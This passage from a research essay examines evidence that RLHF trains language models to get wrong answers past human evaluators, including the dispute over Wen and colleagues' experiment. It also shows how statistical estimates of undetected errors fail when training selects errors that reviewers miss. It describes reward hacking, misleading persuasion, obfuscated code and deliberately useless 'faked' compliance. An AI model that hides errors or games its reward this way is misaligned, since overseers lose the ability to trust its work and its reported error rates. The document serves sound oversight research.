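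The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. It also avoided errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its structure was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed 32.6%. The evaluator couldn't follow it and wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all three.

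Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier called a *probe*. This method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

### Training on correct answers instead

In a comparison run, the researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less than in the main runs.

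Approval could fall because nothing in this run rewarded good explanations. Evaluators often found the story model's arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which counted as not approving.

In this run, reinforcement learning alone didn't make wrong answers much more convincing, so the reward must have mattered. The later criticism is mostly about whether the rewards in the main runs were like those that companies use, which this run didn't test.

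### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on the experiment. When they reran the story task with the general reward model, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

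The reason was in the code. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so the researchers had to shorten some stories, but the code cut them to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer, and its answer was no for about 86–88% of the questions.

This leaves very little room for accuracy to improve. A model that answered the other 12–14% of questions perfectly and guessed the rest would get about 57% right, unless the questions contained hints. The 52% and 50% in the original experiment are close to what guessing would produce. Accuracy unsurprisingly barely changed, since the model couldn't learn to answer most of the questions correctly.

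The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. They couldn't check whether a quotation was real or an answer was correct, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good. A model that couldn't find the answer could therefore still earn a higher reward by becoming more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard pipeline and contrasted it with experiments that deliberately induce misleading behaviour. Chandna and colleagues argue that these faults put the experiment closer to the deliberate kind, and say that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the faults. A table in the paper's appendix lists no story among the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it lists none among the language model's inputs either, although that model saw part of the story. Few readers would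 have realised from the table that the reward model scored answers without access to the story.

### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the language model and the general reward model the full stories. This required Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and told the reward model which quotations really came from the story.

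Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward increased in both experiments, but this time the increase came at least partly from more correct answers.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes. The model learned to do little better than guess, so access to the full story explains most of the gain in accuracy. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new instructions had removed that small decline, which suggests that the original pattern was fragile.

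The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model might respond by writing denser code, which would be harder to read for reasons unrelated to human approval. Chandna and colleagues didn't repair and rerun this task. In the December 2025 version of their critique, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

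### The reply

The December version includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they designed the reward models to be flawed, to imitate flawed human supervision. They didn't instruct the model to deceive anyone or explicitly reward it for doing so, and they think it is reasonable to call the deception of human evaluators unintended. They also say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

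The researchers hid the story from the reward model on the grounds that a person with little time can't check a long text either. This seems partly right. Few people can read 3,700 words in three minutes, and real raters often judge answers without checking the sources. But the evaluators in the experiment could search the story for a quotation, and the reward model could not.

The defence is weaker for the shortened stories. Shortening what the language model reads doesn't imitate any weakness of human raters, and a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would presumably fix them. The paper should also have described both choices, because its claim depended so much on the training being ordinary.

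### What the repaired run did not measure

Chandna and colleagues had no human evaluators, and they repaired only one of the three set-ups, partly because their computing power was limited and each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They question how strong the effect is when hired annotators provide the ratings.

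They argue that a model probably has to learn to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people, so preventing the first should largely prevent the second. This is plausible, but a model could become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. In the repaired run, 28% of the answers were still wrong after training, and nobody knows whether people would have found those harder to reject than the wrong answers from before training.

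The residual error rate would probably have fallen anyway. Suppose evaluators accept 65% of right answers, about the same as in the table above. If 49% of answers are correct and evaluators accept 46.7% of the wrong ones, 43% of approved answers are wrong. If 72% are correct, the share of approved answers that are wrong falls to 30%, even if evaluators now accept 70.2% of the wrong ones, as in the original experiment. If they accepted every wrong answer, the share would be 37%.

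The repaired run therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training makes approved work worse overall, at least on this task. It is much weaker evidence about whether each remaining error becomes harder to catch, which matters to anyone who wants to keep using a reviewer detection probability measured before training.

### Later experiments

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF, but did not directly measure how many errors people miss. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked much more often, including vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. The increases were smaller on questions about politics, ranging from about 4% to 10%.

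These results fit the original claim that satisfaction and honesty can move in opposite directions. They don't give a rate of missed errors, though, because a response can contain empty rhetoric and still be correct, and an evaluator may notice an unverified claim but like the response anyway.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no such effect on "faking", in which a model seems to comply with a harmful request but deliberately gives a useless answer. Across six public models, those trained only on example answers faked slightly more often than those also trained on preferences, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). With so few models, only a large difference would have been significant. Because faking is a response to harmful requests, it may have little to do with whether ordinary wrong answers become more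 convincing.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a preregistered study of released models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. *Reward hacking* means earning a higher reward without doing better at what the reward was supposed to measure. The study describes Wen and colleagues' experiment as the closest earlier result and reports a mild form of the problem in models that nobody had set out to corrupt. This partly answers the objection that the effect appears only in faulty set-ups. But the study observed only the models' behaviour, and a reviewer can catch a fake citation by looking it up.

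### How often training hides errors

The original experiment found that human evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues disputed what caused this and how far it generalises, but not the finding itself. Together, the two studies are convincing evidence that a model can learn to get people to accept wrong answers when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

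These results don't establish how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The rise of 18 to 24 points in the share of wrong outputs accepted probably overestimates the effect of well-run training on questions like these, where the model can learn the right answer and the reward model can check it. It could be more realistic for work that raters can't check, such as a long technical argument outside their field. The programming result is harder to dismiss than the story results, because its reward depended on running the code and its faults were milder. But it involved only ten evaluators, and nobody has published a version that fixes those faults.

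A next step would be to show people the wrong answers from the repaired run. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point rise from 46.7% would require about 390 wrong answers from each model. At the accuracies Chandna and colleagues measured, that means judging about 2,200 answers in total, which would take 110 hours at three minutes each. Wen and colleagues' original study used 150.

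## What the estimates do when errors are selected to escape review

Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could count the wrong answers that people accepted. An organisation without a key has to estimate the number, mostly by extrapolating from the errors that reviewers find. If training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss, most of these estimates will fall even when the total number of errors stays the same.

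### Why the estimates depend on easy errors

Suppose a reviewer finds error *j* with probability *p*ⱼ. One reviewer then finds Σ*p*ⱼ errors on average, and two independent reviewers with the same skills have Σ*p*ⱼ² finds in common. The two-reviewer formula therefore gives roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{\left(\sum_j p_j\right)^2}{\sum_j p_j^2} \le N.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, as in Chao's lower bound, and the two sides are equal only if all errors are equally hard to find. An error that reviewers find half the time adds 0.5 to the numerator's sum and 0.25 to the denominator's. An error they find 5% of the time adds 0.05 and 0.0025. An error they can't find adds nothing to either sum, but still counts towards *N*.

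Training for approval tends to make hard-to-detect errors a larger share of the total. As a simple model, suppose developers repeatedly train on the outputs that passed review, so that an error survives each round with probability 1 − *p*ⱼ. Errors that reviewers find half the time survive with probability 0.5, and those they find 5% of the time survive with probability 0.95, so the ratio of hard errors to easy ones nearly doubles each round. If the two kinds were equally common at first, there would be about seven hard errors for every easy one after three rounds and about thirteen after four.

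Filtering like this would also reduce the total number of errors. RLHF may not, because a model that can't find the right answer can still learn to give a wrong one that is harder to fault. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval rose while correctness barely changed. More training could therefore make the estimates worse, whereas adaptive bias in fuzzing seems to fade as a run continues.

### The same batch before and after training

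Suppose a batch of outputs contains 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones before training. Training replaces 80 of the easy errors with hard ones. The experts in the last row re-grade the outputs that one reviewer passed, and catch 90% of the easy errors and 40% of the hard ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors (a reviewer finds 50%) | 100 | 20 |
| Hard errors (a reviewer finds 5%) | 100 | 180 |
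| True total | 200 | 200 |
| Errors one reviewer finds | 55 | 19 |
| Estimated total, using seeds that reviewers find half the time | 110 | 38 |
| Estimated total, using two reviewers | 120 | 66 |
| Errors that escape one reviewer | 145 | 181 |
| Escaped errors that experts find | 83 | 77 |

The seeding estimate falls by about two thirds because the seeds are as easy to find as before, while most of the natural errors are now hard to find. Choosing better seeds at the start would not have prevented this. If half the seeds had been easy and half hard, reviewers would have found 27.5% of them, and the estimate before training would have been exactly 200. After training, the same seeds would give an estimate of 69.

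The two-reviewer estimate falls less because the overlap between the reviewers also shrinks. Subtracting the errors that either reviewer found leaves an estimate of 35 missed errors before training and 34 afterwards, while the true numbers are 115 and 167.

Re-grading is the most accurate of the three, but it also gets the direction of the change wrong. The experts find 57% of the escaped errors before training and 43% afterwards. If the organisation measured the 57% before training and kept using it afterwards, it would estimate that escaped errors had fallen from 145 to 135, when they had risen to 181.

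The estimates can also exaggerate a real improvement. If training removed the 80 easy errors without adding hard ones, the total would fall by 40%, from 200 to 120. The seeding estimate would fall by 73%, from 110 to 30, and the two-reviewer estimate by 64%, from 120 to 43.

### Different totals, same data

Even with more reviewers, we can't work out the number of hard errors from how many people found each error unless we make further assumptions. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that animal populations of very different sizes can produce essentially the same data, so even a very large sample doesn't help. The same mathematics applies to errors.

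Link gave a clear example in a reply printed with *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006), and Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, put population sizes to it. In terms of errors, suppose four equally skilled reviewers read two documents:

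- Document A contains 256 errors. Each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding each of 192 errors and a 75% chance of finding each of the other 64.
- Document B contains 384 errors. Their detection probabilities follow a smooth curve, a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2, and many are close to zero.

In each document, the reviewers find 195 errors on average. Exactly one reviewer finds 84 of these, exactly two find 54, exactly three find 36, and all four find 21. But the reviewers miss 61 errors in document A and 189 in document B.

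This is because, on average, each reviewer finds 96 errors in either document, any two reviewers both find 48, any three all find 30, and all four find 21. These four numbers are the sums of *p*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ², *p*ⱼ³ and *p*ⱼ⁴ over all the errors, and they determine the expected number of errors found by one, two, three or four people. The total number of errors is the sum of *p*ⱼ⁰, which the reviewers' lists don't provide.

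The number of errors found varies more from trial to trial for document B, which gives a weak clue about which population is correct. Farcomeni and Tardella simulated a test that used this clue to choose between the two populations. It chose correctly 76% of the time when the smaller population was correct, but only 41% of the time when the larger one was. That is not much better than guessing, and a real organisation wouldn't know that there were only two possibilities.

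Even if every error has some chance of being caught, the data can fit very different numbers of undetected errors. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) describes two animal populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of turning up in one of six searches. Both populations produce the same data, but one has 15 unseen animals per 100 seen and the other has 22. In another of Link's examples, even nine searches can't distinguish between 11 and 19 unseen animals per 100 seen.

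Holzmann and colleagues reply that the data do determine the total if one knows what form the variation takes. For example, four reviewers are enough if there are exactly two levels of difficulty. The batch with 200 errors has exactly two, so in principle four reviewers could arrive at the right total. But they would find only about 52 errors after training, too few for a stable estimate. They would also have to know that there were only two levels, which would be hard to check because a third group of errors that they almost never found would hardly change the data.

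Estimation methods rely on assumptions even when these are unstated. The simple jackknife gives an estimate of 258 errors for each document, which is nearly right for document A and far too low for document B. In the reply printed with Holzmann and colleagues' paper, Link therefore prefers clearly stated assumptions, even if they are easy to attack.

### Stating the assumption or narrowing the question

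Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, recommend stating the assumption that links missed items to found ones and checking how the estimate changes under other assumptions. If no assumption can be justified, they recommend against publishing an estimate.

With two reviewers, the usual assumption is independence. We can relax it by letting *ω* be the odds that B finds an error that A found, divided by the odds that B finds one that A missed. If A finds *a* errors, B finds *b* and they share *c*, the estimated number that both missed is

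$$\hat{m} = \omega\,\frac{(a-c)(b-c)}{c}.$$

Independence means *ω* = 1. In the batch with 200 errors, the true *ω* before training is about 3.3, and using it gives the correct estimate of 115 missed errors. Training raises *ω* to about 5.0. If the organisation kept using 3.3, it would estimate 111 missed errors after training, when there are 167. Training can therefore make a correct assumption about *ω* wrong, and the organisation can't detect this from the two reviewers' lists.

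Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of items whose chance of being found at least once is above a stated threshold. The total is hard to estimate because an error found despite a 1% chance of detection has to count as about 100 similar errors. If detection probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error of a simple estimator is infinite, even if one knows the detection probability of every item found. With a 10% threshold, each error found counts as at most ten.

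Counting only errors that reviewers have more than a set chance of finding makes the estimate more reliable by narrowing what it measures. In the batch with 200 errors, two reviewers together have a 75% chance of finding an easy error and just under a 10% chance of finding a hard one. With a 10% threshold, only the easy errors are counted, and the count falls from 100 to 20 after training. Both counts are correct, but a reader who saw them without the threshold would conclude that training had removed four fifths of the errors.

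### When the estimate is too high

None of these estimates is guaranteed to be a lower bound in practice, because false alarms can raise them a lot. Suppose that after training, each of the two reviewers also reports 15 false alarms, with none in common. Each list grows from 19 entries to 34, and the estimate rises from 66 to 212, slightly above the true total of 200. Chao's estimator is even more sensitive, because it squares the number of entries that only one reviewer reported. With four reviewers and ten false alarms each, its estimate rises from 101 to 309.

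The estimate is also too high when reviewers specialise. When two software inspectors divided the work, the formula gave 605 errors instead of 200. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, discuss estimates of modern slavery based on the overlap between lists kept by police, charities and other organisations. In the British data, 2,523 of 2,744 known potential victims were on only one list, and the government estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000. If the organisations mostly deal with different kinds of victim, that estimate could be too high.

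Seeds that are harder to find than natural errors have the same effect. If reviewers found only 5% of the seeds, the estimate for the batch with 200 errors would be 1,100 before training and 380 afterwards. Someone who planted very subtle errors to be cautious could therefore greatly overestimate the total and still see the estimate fall when the true number hadn't changed.

Chance also affects the estimate more after training, because the reviewers find fewer errors in common. They share about five on average. If they shared three, the estimated total would be 120 errors, and if they shared nine, it would be 40. When each reviewer finds 19 errors and they share five, Webster and Kemp's formulas give about 45 missed errors, with a standard deviation of 30. Before training, when each found 55 and they shared 25, the standard deviation was 14. Even the larger standard deviation is too small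 to explain the gap between 45 and the true 167 missed errors, which arises because the formulas assume that all errors are equally hard to find.

### Reviewers kept out of training

A company can keep some human reviewers or critics out of training, so that the model isn't rewarded for getting past them. Suppose an outside reviewer finds 50% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. After training, this reviewer finds 64 errors and the ordinary reviewer finds 19, with about eight found by both. The two-reviewer formula then gives 158 errors, much closer to the true total of 200 than the 66 it gives with two ordinary reviewers.

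The outside reviewer doesn't have to be especially good. If two reviewers work independently and one is equally likely to find every error, the formula gives the right total on average, even if the other finds some kinds of error much more easily than others. Bron and colleagues use a similar approach to search for relevant documents. Four of their five search programs rank documents by predicted relevance, and the fifth picks them at random, so it can reach documents that the others would all rank low. This makes the search less efficient. Their method requires a person to read 33% of the documents on average to find 95% of the relevant ones, compared with 22% for the best alternative.

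Random selection works there because a person can recognise a relevant document after opening it. A reviewer who checks a randomly selected wrong answer may still miss the error. Keeping some reviewers' judgments out of training therefore helps only if those reviewers notice errors that the training reviewers miss. If both groups have the same education and the same ten minutes to review, the estimate may be as low as before.

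Outside reviewers may also lose their advantage over time. If a company trains ten models and releases the one in which these reviewers find the fewest errors, it selects for errors that they miss too. This selection is weaker than in training, but it gets stronger with each model the company compares.

### Seeds from the trained model

Seeds could come from the trained model. If 10% of the seeds were easy and 90% hard, like the natural errors after training, a reviewer would find 9.5% of them. Dividing the 19 natural errors the reviewer finds by 9.5% gives the correct total of 200.

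Estimating such a low detection rate precisely requires many seeds. If reviewers found 10 of 100, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 5% to 18%, so the estimated total could be from about 110 to 390. Narrowing the margin of error to about a fifth of the estimated rate would take roughly 900 seeds.

It is also unclear where to get examples of wrong answers. A company could ask the model to write them on purpose, but these may not resemble the errors it makes when asked for a correct answer. Wen and colleagues' probe, for example, worked on deliberately flawed programs but barely on those from the model trained for approval. Collecting the model's natural errors avoids this problem, but people have to find them first, and they will tend to find the errors that are easier to spot.

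### Answers and outcomes that reviewers don't control

The most direct source of natural errors is tasks whose answers can be checked by other means, such as calculations or programs with thorough tests. The company can have reviewers judge the model's answers without seeing the check, then count the wrong answers they accept. This gives a detection rate for errors the trained model actually makes.

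Applying the detection rate from checkable tasks to other tasks assumes that the model's errors are equally hard to find on tasks nobody can check. This may be wrong because developers can also reward correct answers on checkable tasks, which removes much of the incentive to hide errors there. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors on checkable tasks but only 9.5% on the others. If the other tasks contain 200 errors, reviewers will find 19, and dividing by 30% will give an estimate of about 63.

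Later outcomes, such as a program crashing or a cancer appearing, can also reveal errors no matter how convincing the output was. But they reveal only errors whose consequences somebody traces back to the output. A customer who follows bad financial advice, for example, may never learn that better advice existed. Outcomes may also take so long to appear that the company has replaced the model by the time it learns how many errors escaped review.

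### Comparing stages of training

A company can have the same reviewers and experts judge outputs from before and after training, without knowing which are which. If the number of errors found drops, the pattern of finds may help explain why. Here are three possible results of training on the batch with 200 errors, all of which leave 20 easy ones:

| | 180 hard errors remain | 180 invisible errors remain | No other errors remain |
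|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Errors one reviewer finds | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Estimated total, using two reviewers | 66 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of A's finds that B also finds | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Escaped errors that experts find | 77 | 81 | 9 |

Before training, B found 46% of the errors that A found. A fall to 29% is a sign that the errors have become harder to find, especially if reviewers still find half of the seeded errors. But if the remaining errors are invisible to ordinary reviewers, the share rises to 50%, just as it would if training had removed those errors. Only the experts' results distinguish the last two columns, and they do so only because the table assumes that experts still catch 40% of the errors ordinary reviewers can't see.

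Binette and Steorts describe a way to test an estimator on parts of the data where the true total is known. With a third reviewer, C, the team could use A's and B's lists to estimate how many errors C found. In the batch with 200 errors, the estimate would be 51 before training, when C found 55, and 12 afterwards, when C found 19, so the team could see that its estimates had become less accurate. The test still overstates their accuracy, because easy errors are overrepresented on C's list. After training, the estimate for C's list is 62% of the true number, while the estimate for the whole batch is only 33%. Invisible errors would not affect the test.

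Link advises finding out what makes some items harder to detect and adjusting for it. For a chatbot's answers, this might mean grouping them by length, subject or apparent confidence. But training can change which errors escape within each group, so a detection rate measured on short medical answers before training may not apply afterwards.

### Whether a lower bound is still useful

Webster and Kemp accept that their method fails worst when some items are much harder to find than the rest, but they argue that a lower bound is better than no estimate. Bron and colleagues give an example of how a lower bound can help. In one simulated search, their programs had found 92 of 120 relevant documents, and Chao's estimator put the total at 116, which was slightly too low but high enough to show that the search should continue. However, nothing had selected the missed documents to escape the search.

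Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues would give no estimate without a justified assumption, and people have long disagreed about this. According to Binette and Steorts, in the 1820s the statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up on a related method of estimating populations after a critic questioned its assumptions. Similar disputes have since arisen over estimates of disease and modern slavery.

Whether the estimates are still useful probably depends on the decision. Suppose a company refuses to release a batch with more than 100 errors. Before training, the estimates of 110 and 120 are both too low, but the company would correctly reject the batch using either one. After training, the estimates of 38 and 66 would lead it to release a batch that still contains 200 errors. If false alarms and specialisation are under control, a high estimate is a good reason to reject the work, but a low one is a weak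 reason to accept it.

Using the estimate to track progress is riskier, because a fall could mean that the model makes fewer errors or that its errors have become harder to find. A rise is ambiguous too. If developers trained the model to explain its work more clearly, 80 of the hard errors might become easy to find again, and the two-reviewer estimate would rise from 66 back to 120. The batch would contain no more errors than before, and reviewers would catch more of them, but a company that judged its models by this estimate would conclude that the new training had made the model worse.
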